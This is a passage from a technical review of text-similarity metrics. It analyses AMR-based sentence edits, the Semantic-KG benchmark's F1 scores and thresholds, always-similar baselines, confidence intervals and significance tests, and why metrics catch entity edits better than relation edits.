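A knowledge graph is only useful for texts about the facts it contains, but Li and colleagues can start from almost any English sentence. One model converts the sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of who does what to whom. For "The snake bites the tiger", the graph links biting to the snake as the biter and to the tiger as the one bitten. If a rule swaps the two animals in the graph, a second model can turn the new graph into "The tiger bites the snake".

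The researchers used five rules: negating a concept, swapping two nodes, deleting a node at the edge of the graph, replacing a word with its antonym, and replacing a word with a more general term, such as "snake" with "animal". They then used an entailment model to score how likely each new sentence was to contradict the original, and kept only those that scored above 90%. They tested only embedding models. The filter would be a poor choice for testing entailment models, since it selects cases that one such model classifies with high confidence.

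Two people reviewed 200 of the edited sentences and judged that the meaning had changed in 98–100% of them, depending on the dataset and the reviewer. They rated 34–45% as less fluent than the original and 18–36% as more fluent. But the paper's examples show that the software sometimes changes more than the rule specifies. In a sentence where it should only have replaced a word with its antonym, it changed the name of the politician David Willetts to "David Blankts". The label "changed meaning" is therefore more reliable than the label for the type of change.

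### What the edited sentences showed about embeddings

Li and colleagues tested 29 embedding models on groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an edited version of the original. A model passed if the paraphrase had a higher cosine similarity with the original than the edited version did. The paraphrases taken from PAWS shared 90% of their words with the originals on average, and those written by ChatGPT shared 40%.

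| Model | Passed, PAWS paraphrases | Passed, ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 29 models | 93% | 58% |
| LaBSE (best on PAWS) | 97% | 55% |
| sentence-t5-large (best on ChatGPT paraphrases) | 96% | 82% |

The researchers used the same five rules on both sets, but most models did far worse when the paraphrases used different words. Six of the 29 passed fewer than half the tests with ChatGPT paraphrases. The two sets also had different original sentences, so wording is the most likely cause but may not be the only one. A study that used only PAWS could have concluded that nearly all of these models handle changes in meaning well.

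Antonyms misled the models most often, in 31% of cases, followed by negation (29%), role swaps (21%), deletions (10%) and more general terms (9%). The low rate for deletions is weak evidence that embeddings detect missing information. Ordinary omissions rarely contradict the original, so the filter would have removed most of them. Some of the remaining deletions reversed the meaning. For example, deleting the negation node turned "The reason for the crash is not known" into a statement that the reason was known. The filter may also have removed many ordinary edits that replaced a term with a more general one.

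The ranking of the models depended less on the filter. When the researchers instead selected sentences that the entailment model considered neutral with a probability of 50–80%, the new ranking correlated at 0.91 with the old one, and sentence-t5-large was still first. The correlation with the models' ranking on MTEB, a large general benchmark for embeddings, was only 0.54. The highest-ranked of these models on MTEB came 19th in this test.

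### Whether an omission changes the meaning

The two projects treat omissions differently. Wei and colleagues label a pair as dissimilar whenever they delete something from one graph. Li and colleagues left out a pair in which deleting the speaker turned "I'm happy that things are going so well" into "Happy things are going so well", because they considered it arguably still a paraphrase. The entailment model gave a 96.2% probability that the new sentence followed from the original.

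Both choices are defensible because people compare texts for different purposes. If a reference answer includes a warning that drug A increases the effect of drug B, an answer without the warning is incomplete and could be dangerous. If the shorter text is a summary, the writer may have left out a detail on purpose. A single label cannot cover both cases, nor can it show that the shorter text follows from the longer one but not the other way round.

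Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs rest on a closed-world assumption, which treats any missing fact as false. Under this assumption, deleting the link between drug A and drug B amounts to denying the effect that the link represents, so the original and edited texts conflict. Most readers would instead infer nothing about the effect from the shorter text. This objection applies less to replacements because the new text contains a different claim, even if both claims can be true. For example, one edit changes a film's "director" to "cast member", and the same person can be both.

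The prompt for the language-model judges in the same study adds to the ambiguity because it defines texts as dissimilar if they describe different concepts or different relationships between concepts, but doesn't cover missing facts. A judge that rates a text with one omission as similar to the original could be following the prompt correctly and still be marked wrong. Low scores on deletions may partly reflect this disagreement about the definition of similarity.

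The labels are also binary, so a text that lacks one fact out of 12 gets the same label as one that lacks most of them, although a user might accept the first and reject the second. Wei and colleagues suggest that later versions could use graded labels based on the number of edits or the similarity of the graphs.

Finally, texts by GPT-4o may not represent the texts that people want to compare. Both texts in a faithful pair come from the same model, follow the same instructions and use identical names. Two people describing the same facts would probably differ more in their abbreviations, pronouns and level of detail. With metrics based on wording, these faithful pairs may therefore be easier to recognise than pairs in which a person wrote one text and a model wrote the other.

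## Turning similarity scores into a verdict: thresholds and F1

Most tests label each pair as similar or different, and most decisions based on a similarity score are also yes or no. Developers therefore set a threshold. Pairs that score at or above it count as similar, and the rest as different.

Many software tools come with a fixed threshold. Frias found that LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models, has a check that by default counts an answer as correct if its cosine with the reference is at least 0.8. LangChain, a similar library, has a filter that treats documents as redundant at 0.95. Frias read the code of nine such checks and found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

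Researchers more often fit the threshold to labelled pairs. In *Semantic-KG*, Wei and colleagues split their pairs into validation and test sets. For each metric, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the validation pairs, then reported the F1 on the test pairs. The language-model judges in the study answer "yes" or "no", so they don't need a threshold.

### Precision, recall and F1

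This detection F1 uses the same formula as the F1 in ROUGE and BERTScore, but it counts pairs of texts instead of words. "Similar" is the positive class. The invented example below has 50 faithful and 50 altered pairs.

| | Metric says "similar" | Metric says "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful pair | 45 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false negatives, FN) |
| Altered pair | 20 (false positives, FP) | 30 (true negatives, TN) |

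precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 45/65 = 0.69

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 45/50 = 0.90

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 90/115 = 0.78

Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are faithful, and recall is the share of faithful pairs that the metric accepts. The formulas for precision, recall and F1 all leave out true negatives, which are the altered pairs that the metric correctly rejects. If the test had another 1,000 of these, the metric's F1 would still be 0.78.

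A program can fit a threshold by trying every score in the validation set. Suppose there are three references, each with a faithful and an altered candidate. The faithful candidates score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, and the matching altered candidates score 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60.

| Threshold | Faithful pairs accepted | Altered pairs accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.40 |
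| 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.57 |
| 0.65 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.67 |

The program would choose 0.65, although this accepts two of the three altered texts.

### The always-similar baseline

The last row of the table accepts every pair and still has an F1 of 0.67. If half the pairs are faithful, a method that always says "similar" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so

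F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

Labeling every pair as similar gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b), where b is the share of faithful pairs. On a balanced test this is about 0.67, so an F1 of 0.70 is only slightly better than not reading the texts.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that accepting everything is the best strategy for an uninformative metric, one whose scores have no relation to the labels. Suppose a of the n pairs are faithful, so b = a/n, and the metric accepts c pairs at random. On average, bc of these will be faithful, and the expected F1 is

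2bc / (a + c)

Accepting more pairs at random always raises the expected F1. With 50 faithful pairs out of 100, accepting 25 at random gives an expected F1 of 0.33, accepting 50 gives 0.50, and accepting all 100 gives 0.67, because recall rises while precision stays at about 0.5. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, would stay at about 50% however many pairs were accepted.

Maximising F1 also leads to lenient thresholds for metrics that carry some information. Lipton and colleagues showed that if the score is an accurate probability that a pair is faithful, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the metric can reach. If that highest F1 is 0.70, any pair with at least a 35% chance of being faithful should be accepted, even though most pairs near the threshold are altered. Developers can't apply this rule directly to raw cosines, because they are not probabilities. Someone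 checking medical answers would probably want a stricter threshold than the one that maximises F1.

### Identical scores for deleted relations

Two very different methods in the *Semantic-KG* study may have accepted nearly every pair: GPT-3.5, prompted as a judge, and DeBERTa-Large-MNLI, an entailment model that estimates whether one text follows from another. Their F1 scores on pairs with deleted relations were identical in three of the four datasets. Wei and colleagues do not report the verdicts behind these scores, but the counts below reproduce both the F1 values and the published standard errors.

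| Dataset | F1 of both methods | Faithful pairs accepted | Faithful pairs rejected | Altered pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globi | 0.672 | 40 | 0 | 39 |
| FinDKG | 0.692 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Oregano | 0.717 | 57 | 0 | 45 |

On Globi and Oregano, these counts are consistent with the methods labeling every pair "similar". On FinDKG, though, both methods seem to have rejected one faithful pair.

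F1 ignores true negatives, so we can't tell from it how many altered pairs the two methods rejected. If they rejected none on Oregano, the test set had 57 faithful and 45 altered pairs, and the always-similar baseline was 0.717. If the test set had 57 of each, they rejected 12 altered pairs and slightly beat a baseline of 0.667. It seems more likely that they accepted every pair on both Globi and Oregano, since that would give them identical scores, which would rarely happen if each made its own mistakes. Half the pairs in the full dataset are faithful, but a random split could easily produce a test set with 57 faithful and 45 altered pairs.

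The baseline can therefore differ between combinations of dataset and edit, so Oregano's 0.717 isn't necessarily a better result than Globi's 0.672. If we use 0.667 as an approximate baseline for all of them, 23 of the study's 224 F1 scores are below what accepting every pair would score, and 22 of those are for relation edits.

### ROUGE-1's score of 0.061

The lowest score in the study is ROUGE-1's 0.061 for replaced relations on FinDKG. It is easy to read this as a failure to notice the edits, but the arithmetic points to the opposite problem. Solving the F1 formula for recall gives

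recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1)

With an F1 of 0.061, recall is 3.1% if precision is 1, 3.2% if precision is 0.5, and 4.4% if precision is 0.1. Recall could be high only if precision were about 0.03. That combination is impossible when about half the pairs are faithful, because a metric that accepts every faithful pair has a precision of at least about 0.5.

ROUGE-1 appears to have accepted only one of the 32 faithful pairs and none of the altered pairs, since these counts best fit the published figures. Wei and colleagues say the score is low because the metric can't detect changed relationships, and warn that a ROUGE-based checker could miss false statements in a financial report. But at this threshold, the checker would reject almost every report, including correct ones.

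Lipton and colleagues point out that F1 treats the two classes differently, so the score depends on which one is counted as positive. If the test set also had 32 altered pairs and "different" were the positive class, the same verdicts would have an F1 of 0.67 (64/95) instead of 0.06. Accuracy would be 33 out of 64, or 52%. The verdicts are useless under any of these measures, but we can't tell from them whether ROUGE-1 could have separated the pairs with a better threshold.

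Such a poor threshold is surprising. Fitting could have chosen a threshold that accepts every pair, which would give an F1 of about 0.667 on the validation pairs, so the chosen threshold should have done at least as well there. An F1 that high requires a recall of at least 50%, but recall on the test pairs was 3%.

Wei and colleagues do not say whether they fitted thresholds separately for each dataset, each type of edit, or all pairs together. A single threshold for all of FinDKG is hard to reconcile with the results. ROUGE-1 reached an F1 of 0.806 there on replaced entities, which requires a recall of at least 67%. The faithful pairs for the two types of edit came from the same process and had similar lengths, so one threshold should have accepted a similar share of each.

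A separate threshold for each combination of dataset and edit is also unlikely, unless the validation pairs differed greatly from the test pairs. Lipton and colleagues describe a "winner's curse", where a bad threshold happens to score best on the data used to choose it. They calculate that, for an uninformative metric, a threshold accepting only the top-scoring example is a persistent risk with fewer than (1 − b)/b² examples, where b is the fraction of examples that are positive. This limit is 90 examples when b is 10% and two when b is 50%.

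A single threshold for each type of edit, shared by all four datasets, would fit the results better. FinDKG's faithful pairs could then have fallen below a threshold that suited the other datasets. A fault in the fitting software is another possible explanation. Either might also explain why Sentence-T5-Base, an embedding model, scored 0.095 and 0.105 on the two relation edits on Globi but 0.790 and 0.714 on the two entity edits.

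### Using a threshold on other models and texts

A threshold that works for one metric may not work for another. Going by the averages that Nikiema and colleagues reported for edited task descriptions, a threshold of 0.8 would accept a typical negated text with MiniLM (0.90) but reject it with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large (0.78). With BERTScore, the same threshold would accept a typical unrelated text (0.82).

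*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) fits a curve for each embedding model that converts its cosines to the scale of human ratings, which makes the scores comparable across models. Like baseline rescaling for BERTScore, the conversion leaves the ranking of pairs unchanged. On two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, the converted scores no longer matched the ratings but were still comparable across models.

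The best threshold also depends on the texts. *ASSESS* (2025) compares formal mathematical statements by structure and meaning, and its best threshold was 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.38 on another. It attributes the difference to richer mathematics, which allows more ways of expressing the same statement, so even equivalent statements look less alike. It recommends testing a range of thresholds instead of relying on one.

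*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) found a similar problem with metrics that check summaries against news articles. The best thresholds for summaries from two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, were so different that a single threshold might work badly on at least one. Semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, can avoid a shared threshold. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* describes a cache that learns a separate threshold for each stored answer.

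### When the share of faithful pairs changes

Even if a threshold works equally well on new texts, its F1 can change, because F1 depends on the share of pairs that are faithful. In the table of 100 pairs above, the metric accepted 90% of the faithful pairs and 40% of the altered ones. If it did the same on a set where only 10% of pairs were faithful, its precision would fall from 0.69 to 0.20 and its F1 from 0.78 to 0.33. An F1 from a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how often an accepted answer will be right in practice, where the share of wrong answers may be very different.

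*Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives a calibrated F1 that removes this dependence by recalculating the score for a chosen share of positives. For an even split, it is

calibrated F1 = 2TPR / (2TPR + FPR + FNR)

TPR is the share of faithful pairs that the metric accepts, FNR is the share of faithful pairs that it rejects, and FPR is the share of altered pairs that it accepts. The example now scores 0.78 on both sets, and a metric that accepts every pair scores 0.667 regardless of the proportion of faithful to altered pairs.

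*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends a simpler measure for evaluating language-model judges. The measure averages the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of altered pairs rejected. Always answering "similar" scores 0.5, as does always answering "different". The example scores (0.90 + 0.60)/2, or 0.75. ROUGE-1's verdicts on FinDKG would score about 0.52, close to chance. Calculating either measure requires the number of altered pairs that a method rejected, which a published F1 alone does not provide.

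### AUC and pairwise ranking

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by asking only whether faithful pairs score higher than altered ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Zhang and colleagues used on PAWS, compares every faithful pair with every altered pair, including pairs with different references. The share of faithful pairs does not systematically affect AUC, so *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) favors it over measures such as F1.

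Pairwise ranking, which Li and colleagues call triplet accuracy, compares only candidates for the same reference. Its result can differ considerably from the AUC. In the earlier example with three references, each faithful candidate scores higher than its own altered version, so pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the second faithful candidate (0.80) scores below the first altered one (0.90), and the third (0.65) scores below two altered ones. Only six of the nine comparisons between faithful and altered candidates are correct, so the AUC is 0.67.

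In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) found the same disagreement in real data. They asked people to introduce one error into each summary of a news article, such as replacing "homegrown" players with "foreign" ones, and collected 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. They then tested 12 metrics by pairwise ranking and by AUC. BARTScore and CoCo most often scored the original above its edited version, but they tended to have poor AUCs. Both depend on the probability a language model assigns to the summary, which probably also varies with length and unusual names. These stay nearly the same within a pair but differ between articles.

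A developer choosing the better of two answers to the same question needs a good pairwise ranking. A developer deciding whether to accept a single answer needs scores that are comparable across questions, which AUC measures better. Li and colleagues were unsure whether pairwise ranking or AUC was more suitable for choosing embedding models, so they combined the two measures with a harmonic mean.

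A metric can get a high AUC by measuring only shared wording. *TRUE* (2022) used AUC to compare metrics that check whether a text is consistent with its source. On BEGIN, one of its datasets, simple word overlap scored above 80 out of 100 because the consistent texts shared far more words with their sources than the inconsistent ones did.

Neither AUC nor pairwise ranking measures how far apart the scores are, so the metrics in Baral's test on statutes could rank every pair correctly even though their scores barely fell.

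## How certain an F1 score is: standard errors and intervals

An F1 score from a test set is an estimate. If Wei and colleagues had sampled other graphs from the same databases, every metric's score would have been slightly different. The standard error is the typical size of such chance differences. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

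Many studies report F1 scores without standard errors or intervals. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) describes an informal search of psychology articles that used language models and reported either F1 or both precision and recall. Fewer than half of these articles gave any measure of uncertainty.

### An approximate standard error

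Recall is the share of faithful pairs that a metric accepts, so its standard error follows from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials. For a recall of p on n faithful pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). F1 is not this kind of share, because its formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), counts true positives twice and has a denominator that depends on how many pairs the metric accepts.

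Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, describe a way around this. They leave out the true negatives, which do not affect F1, and calculate the share of true positives among the remaining pairs:

J = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

If one treats the number of remaining pairs as fixed, J has an ordinary binomial error. A small change in J changes F1 by 2/(1 + J)² times as much, so

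standard error of F1 ≈ 2/(1 + J)² × √(J(1 − J) / (TP + FP + FN))

Suppose a test has 64 faithful and 64 altered pairs, and a metric accepts 56 of the faithful pairs and 20 of the altered ones. Then TP is 56, FP is 20 and FN is 8. J is therefore 56/84, or 0.667, and F1 is 0.80. The standard error of J is 0.051, and multiplying it by 2/1.667², or 0.72, gives a standard error of 0.037 for F1. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.07, so the interval is 0.73 to 0.87. Reducing the margin to 0.03 would take about 750 pairs instead of 128.

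The formula is least reliable for small tests and extreme scores. If a metric makes no mistakes, J is 1 and the standard error is zero, even if the test has only a few pairs. When the score is just below 1, the interval can extend above 1.

### The bootstrap and other intervals

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of an F1 score without a formula for the standard error. A program draws 128 pairs at random from the 128 test pairs, putting each one back before the next draw, so a pair can appear several times or not at all. It calculates F1 on this new sample, then repeats both steps, perhaps 1,000 times. Of 1,000 scores sorted from lowest to highest, the 25th and 975th are the ends of the 95% interval.

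This method also has trouble with small tests. If the metric made no mistakes, every new sample is perfect too, and the interval again has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 examples and found that bootstrap intervals for F1 contained the true value less often than they should. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors in large samples.)

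To fix this, Anglin adds one or two imaginary pairs to each of the four cells (TP, FP, FN and TN) before resampling. With one pair added to each, the F1 in the example becomes 0.79, and a perfect score no longer has a zero-width interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that all combinations of the four cells' shares are equally likely. This also amounts to adding one pair to each cell.

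| Method | 95% interval for an F1 of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| Approximate standard error | 0.73–0.87 |
| Exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval for J, converted to F1 | 0.71–0.87 |
| Wilson interval for J, converted to F1 | 0.72–0.86 |
| Bayesian interval | 0.71–0.86 |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals for precision and recall, combined | 0.69–0.88 |

The Wilson interval is a binomial interval that moves the estimate slightly towards 0.5. Lam and colleagues found that it performed better in simulations than the approximate formula or Clopper-Pearson. For a test of this size, the choice matters little, except for the last method, which *Semantic-KG* uses.

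### Combining bounds for precision and recall

The Clopper-Pearson method uses the observed count to calculate an interval that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true share. The lower bound is the share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper bound is the share at which a count at least as low would have a 2.5% probability.

Wei and colleagues calculated these bounds separately for precision and recall. They then worked out F1 for all four combinations of bounds and used the lowest and highest results as the bounds for F1. In the example, precision is between 0.62 and 0.83 and recall between 0.77 and 0.94, so F1 is between 0.69 and 0.88.

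This interval is guaranteed to cover the true F1 only 90% of the time, because each of the two original intervals can miss its true value up to 5% of the time, so at least one can miss up to 10% of the time. In practice it probably covers more than 95%, because the lower end assumes that precision and recall are both at their worst. In the example, the interval is about a third wider than the one from the approximate standard error. The difference is greater for a perfect score. If a metric correctly accepts 44 faithful pairs and makes no mistakes, the combined method gives a lower bound of 0.92, while a Clopper-Pearson interval for J gives 0.96.

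None of these intervals includes the uncertainty in the threshold, which Wei and colleagues chose on a limited number of validation pairs. The intervals also treat the pairs as independent, although a faithful and an altered pair from the same graph share a text. An unusually worded text could lower both scores, making a mistake more likely on the faithful pair and less likely on the altered one. In that case, assuming independence might overstate the uncertainty. A bootstrap could account for the shared texts by resampling whole graphs instead of single pairs.

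### What the ± figures mean

The *Semantic-KG* tables give each result as "F1 score ± standard error". Two of the perfect scores are 1.000 ± 0.021 and 1.000 ± 0.028, which cannot come from the usual formula because it would give zero. Wei and colleagues describe their intervals but not how they converted them into standard errors. The published numbers fit a simple rule:

± figure = (upper bound − lower bound) / 3.92

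A normal 95% interval is 2 × 1.96, or 3.92, standard errors wide, so the rule converts the interval's width back into a standard error. The table below applies it to four results, using the counts that best fit them.

| Published result | TP | FP | FN | Combined interval | Width / 3.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, replaced entities, Codex: 1.000 ± 0.021 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0.920–1 | 0.021 |
| Gemini-1.5 Pro, replaced relations, FinDKG: 1.000 ± 0.028 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0.891–1 | 0.028 |
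| DeBERTa, deleted relations, Globi: 0.672 ± 0.056 | 40 | 39 | 0 | 0.55–0.77 | 0.056 |
| ROUGE-1, replaced relations, FinDKG: 0.061 ± 0.071 | 1 | 0 | 31 | 0.002–0.279 | 0.071 |

This is a reconstruction. If 0.021 were instead the distance from the score to the lower bound, the test would have needed about 170 faithful pairs, but that part of Codex has only 171 texts in total, including those for validation.

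The ± figures are therefore approximate standard errors, and a 95% margin is about twice as large. Reading 0.672 ± 0.056 as a 95% interval would put the true F1 between 0.62 and 0.73, but the 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.77. A single ± figure also doesn't show that intervals near 0 or 1 are lopsided. The NeurIPS checklist at the end of the paper includes a warning against symmetric error bars that go outside the possible range, as 1.000 ± 0.028 and 0.061 ± 0.071 do.

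### Comparing two metrics on the same pairs

Readers often compare two metrics by checking whether their error bars overlap. This test is too strict, especially when both metrics scored the same pairs. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between them, the standard error of the difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

Suppose two F1 scores each have a standard error of 0.037. Their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by more than about 0.145. But if the scores are independent, a difference of 0.103 is significant at the 5% level, and if their correlation is 0.5, a difference of 0.073 is enough.

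Correlations of this size are common, because a pair that is hard for one method is often hard for another. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, compared two programs that identified grammatical relations, such as subjects and objects. In nine of ten comparisons, the correlation between the relations they found was between 0.29 and 0.53. In another example, two methods had precisions of 49% and 64%. A test that assumed independence gave a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good) of 10–20%, while a test that accounted for the shared data gave one below 4%.

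McNemar's test compares yes-or-no verdicts on the same pairs. It ignores the pairs that both metrics judged correctly and those that both got wrong. If b and c are the numbers of pairs that only one of the two metrics got right, the exact p-value is

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) × (1/2)^(b + c), for i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs from b + c. The formula is the same as for testing whether a coin is fair. The metric in the earlier example was right on 100 of 128 pairs. Suppose a second metric was right on 90, with 14 pairs that only the first got right and four that only the second did. The 95% intervals for their accuracies overlap, and a test that assumed independence would give a p-value of about 0.15. McNemar's test gives 0.03. With five or fewer disagreements, its p-value cannot get as low as 0.05, even if the same metric is right on all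 of them.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning by language models, measured how often six models changed their verdicts in a swap test on the same 30 cases. The models' intervals overlapped substantially, but McNemar's test found significant differences between some of the models.

McNemar's test compares accuracy, and two metrics with equal accuracy can have different F1 scores. A paired bootstrap compares F1 directly. In each round, the program draws one sample of pairs, calculates both metrics' F1 on it, and records the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the result is significant at the 5% level. Yeh instead used a randomisation test. For similarity verdicts, this test would randomly swap the two metrics' verdicts wherever they disagree and count how often the resulting F1 difference is at least as large as the observed one.

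The paired bootstrap becomes too optimistic when the methods being compared disagree on only a few items. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, therefore used the exact McNemar test for its yes-or-no outcomes. The median number of disagreements in its 114 comparisons was 18, and 20 comparisons had fewer than ten. Researchers can also report a paired test and a bootstrap interval together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, returns both, although its interval is for the average difference per item. For one comparison, *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) gives a McNemar p-value of 0.243 and a bootstrap interval of −0.010 to +0.050 for the difference in F1, so neither the test nor the interval shows a reliable difference.

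These tests require verdicts on individual pairs, which the *Semantic-KG* tables do not contain. The 14 methods would also allow 91 pairwise comparisons on each test set, and some would look significant by chance. *C2-Faith* (2026) applies the Bonferroni correction to its comparisons between LLM judges. This correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for 91 comparisons the threshold would fall from 0.05 to about 0.0005.

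### The mixed-effects model

Wei and colleagues instead used a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates separate effects for the factors of interest while allowing for variation between groups, here datasets. They fitted it to the study's 224 F1 scores, one for each combination of 14 methods, four datasets and four types of edit. Besides the intercept, the model has 97 coefficients: 13 for methods, three for edits, 42 for combinations of method and dataset, and 39 for combinations of method and edit.

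The paper reports significant effects of edit type, with coefficients of 0.124 for deleted entities (p = 0.039) and 0.155 for replaced entities (p = 0.010). Because the model includes interactions between method and edit, these coefficients apply only to the reference method and are not averages over all the methods. The reference method is apparently OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the only one without a main coefficient of its own. Its average F1 over the four datasets was 0.769 for deleted relations (the reference edit), 0.894 for deleted entities and 0.924 for replaced entities. The differences from the reference edit match the two coefficients.

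The effect for another method is the reference method's effect plus the other method's interaction coefficient. For deleted entities, the effect is about 0.05 for DeBERTa (0.124 − 0.078) and about 0.38 for Sentence-T5-Base (0.124 + 0.260). The average over all 14 methods is 0.14, so the choice of reference method does not create the pattern. However, the p-value of 0.039 applies to only one embedding model.

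That p-value is also based on very few scores. The model's residual variance, the variation it leaves unexplained, is 0.0073, so the standard error of a difference between two averages of four scores is √(2 × 0.0073/4), or 0.060. The difference of 0.124 is 2.05 times that, which gives the published p-value. The model treats the 224 scores as independent after accounting for its listed effects, but all 14 methods judged the same pairs, so an unusually easy test set could raise many scores together. It also gives every score equal weight, although the published standard errors range from 0.017 to 0.115. F1 was higher for deleted entities than for deleted relations in 54 of the 56 combinations of method and dataset, which is very consistent, but those combinations cover only four datasets.

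Nine of the 97 coefficients have p-values below 0.05, and about five would be expected by chance if there were no real effects. The smallest p-value is 0.002, so none meets the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005. That threshold is strict for a study designed to compare types of edit. Correcting for only the three edit coefficients would give a threshold of 0.017, which the result for replaced entities meets but the result for deleted entities doesn't.

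Some of the significant interactions depend on a single score. The paper reports that Sentence-T5-Base gained more than the reference method on deleted entities (0.260, p = 0.002) and replaced entities (0.216, p = 0.011). Both coefficients use the model's average for deleted relations, which includes an F1 of 0.095 on Globi that probably reflects a bad threshold. If the model had accepted every Globi pair, its F1 there would have been about 0.667. The coefficients would then drop to about 0.12 and 0.07, and neither would be significant.

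The p-values for differences between datasets are also doubtful, because the model accounts for those differences twice. It includes dataset coefficients for each of the 14 methods, which already cover any general difference between datasets, and then adds a random effect for dataset. The size of that random effect cannot be estimated from the scores, but it still increases the standard errors of the coefficients. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.136, whereas the residual variance alone would give 0.060. For example, ROUGE-1's average F1 was 0.236 lower on FinDKG than on Codex, a difference the paper describes as not significant (p = 0.081). With the smaller standard error, the p-value would be about 0.0001.

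## Which edits are caught: deletion or replacement, entity or relation

In tests by Wei and colleagues, similarity metrics detected changed entities much better than changed relations. The table below averages the detection F1 of five metrics over the study's four datasets. Accepting every pair as similar would give an F1 of about 0.667.

| Metric | Relation deletion | Relation replacement | Entity deletion | Entity replacement |
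|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| BLEU | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Sentence-T5-Base | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

All ten averages for entity edits are at least 0.10 above that baseline. For relation edits, the three lowest averages each include a very low score that probably reflects a bad threshold. Excluding those scores, ROUGE-1 averages 0.68 on replaced relations (without FinDKG), and Sentence-T5-Base averages 0.67 on deleted relations and 0.77 on replaced ones (both without Globi).

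Assuming the four test sets are independent, the averages for relation edits have standard errors of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, excluding the two metrics with threshold problems. BLEU on both relation edits and BERTScore on replaced relations are therefore indistinguishable from the baseline of accepting every pair. BERTScore on deleted relations and text-embedding-3-large on both relation edits are more than two standard errors above that baseline. However, much of the embedding model's lead comes from the Codex dataset, without which it averages 0.73 and 0.70.

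These F1 scores understate how much detection varies by type of edit. If a metric accepts every faithful pair on a balanced test, its F1 is 2 / (2 + FPR), where FPR is the share of altered pairs it accepts. Under that assumption, BERTScore's averages would mean it rejected about 7% of the pairs with replaced relations, 36% of those with deleted relations, and 77–79% of those with edited entities.

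### Names stay the same and relations get rephrased

One reason for the pattern is that GPT-4o had to copy every entity's name exactly but could rephrase the relations. A missing name is therefore strong evidence of an edit, and a missing relation word is weak evidence.

Suppose the reference is "drug A targets protein P and increases the effect of drug B, which treats disease D".

| Candidate | Same meaning? | ROUGE-1 F1 |
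|---|---|---|
| drug A acts on protein P and boosts drug B, used against disease D | yes | 0.60 |
| drug A acts on protein P and weakens drug B, used against disease D | no | 0.60 |
| drug A acts on protein P and boosts drug C, used against disease D | no | 0.53 |

"Boosts" already matched nothing in the reference, so changing it to "weakens" doesn't lower the score, but changing "B" to "C" removes a match that every faithful text would have.

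Names are also often rare, and a text may repeat the name of an entity with several links because the entity takes part in several facts. One sample text in the prompt for Globi mentions the species *Neotoma mexicana* twice, so replacing it would change four words. A relation usually appears once, in a word or short phrase. Sentence embeddings may also be more sensitive to names, since Nikolaev and Padó found that nouns affected cosine similarity more than verbs did.

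Replacement names were nearly always new to the text as well. If the program had often picked an entity already in the graph, the number of different entities would have fallen noticeably. On Codex it fell only from 11.56 to 11.54 on average, and it changed just as little in the other datasets.

Deleting a relation, by contrast, leaves every entity in the graph. The altered text must still mention all of them, so a metric has to detect that one statement about them is missing. Wei and colleagues conclude that traditional metrics are probably enough for checking whether two texts cover the same entities, but their results support this only for texts that use identical names.

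### Why BLEU falls behind on replaced entities

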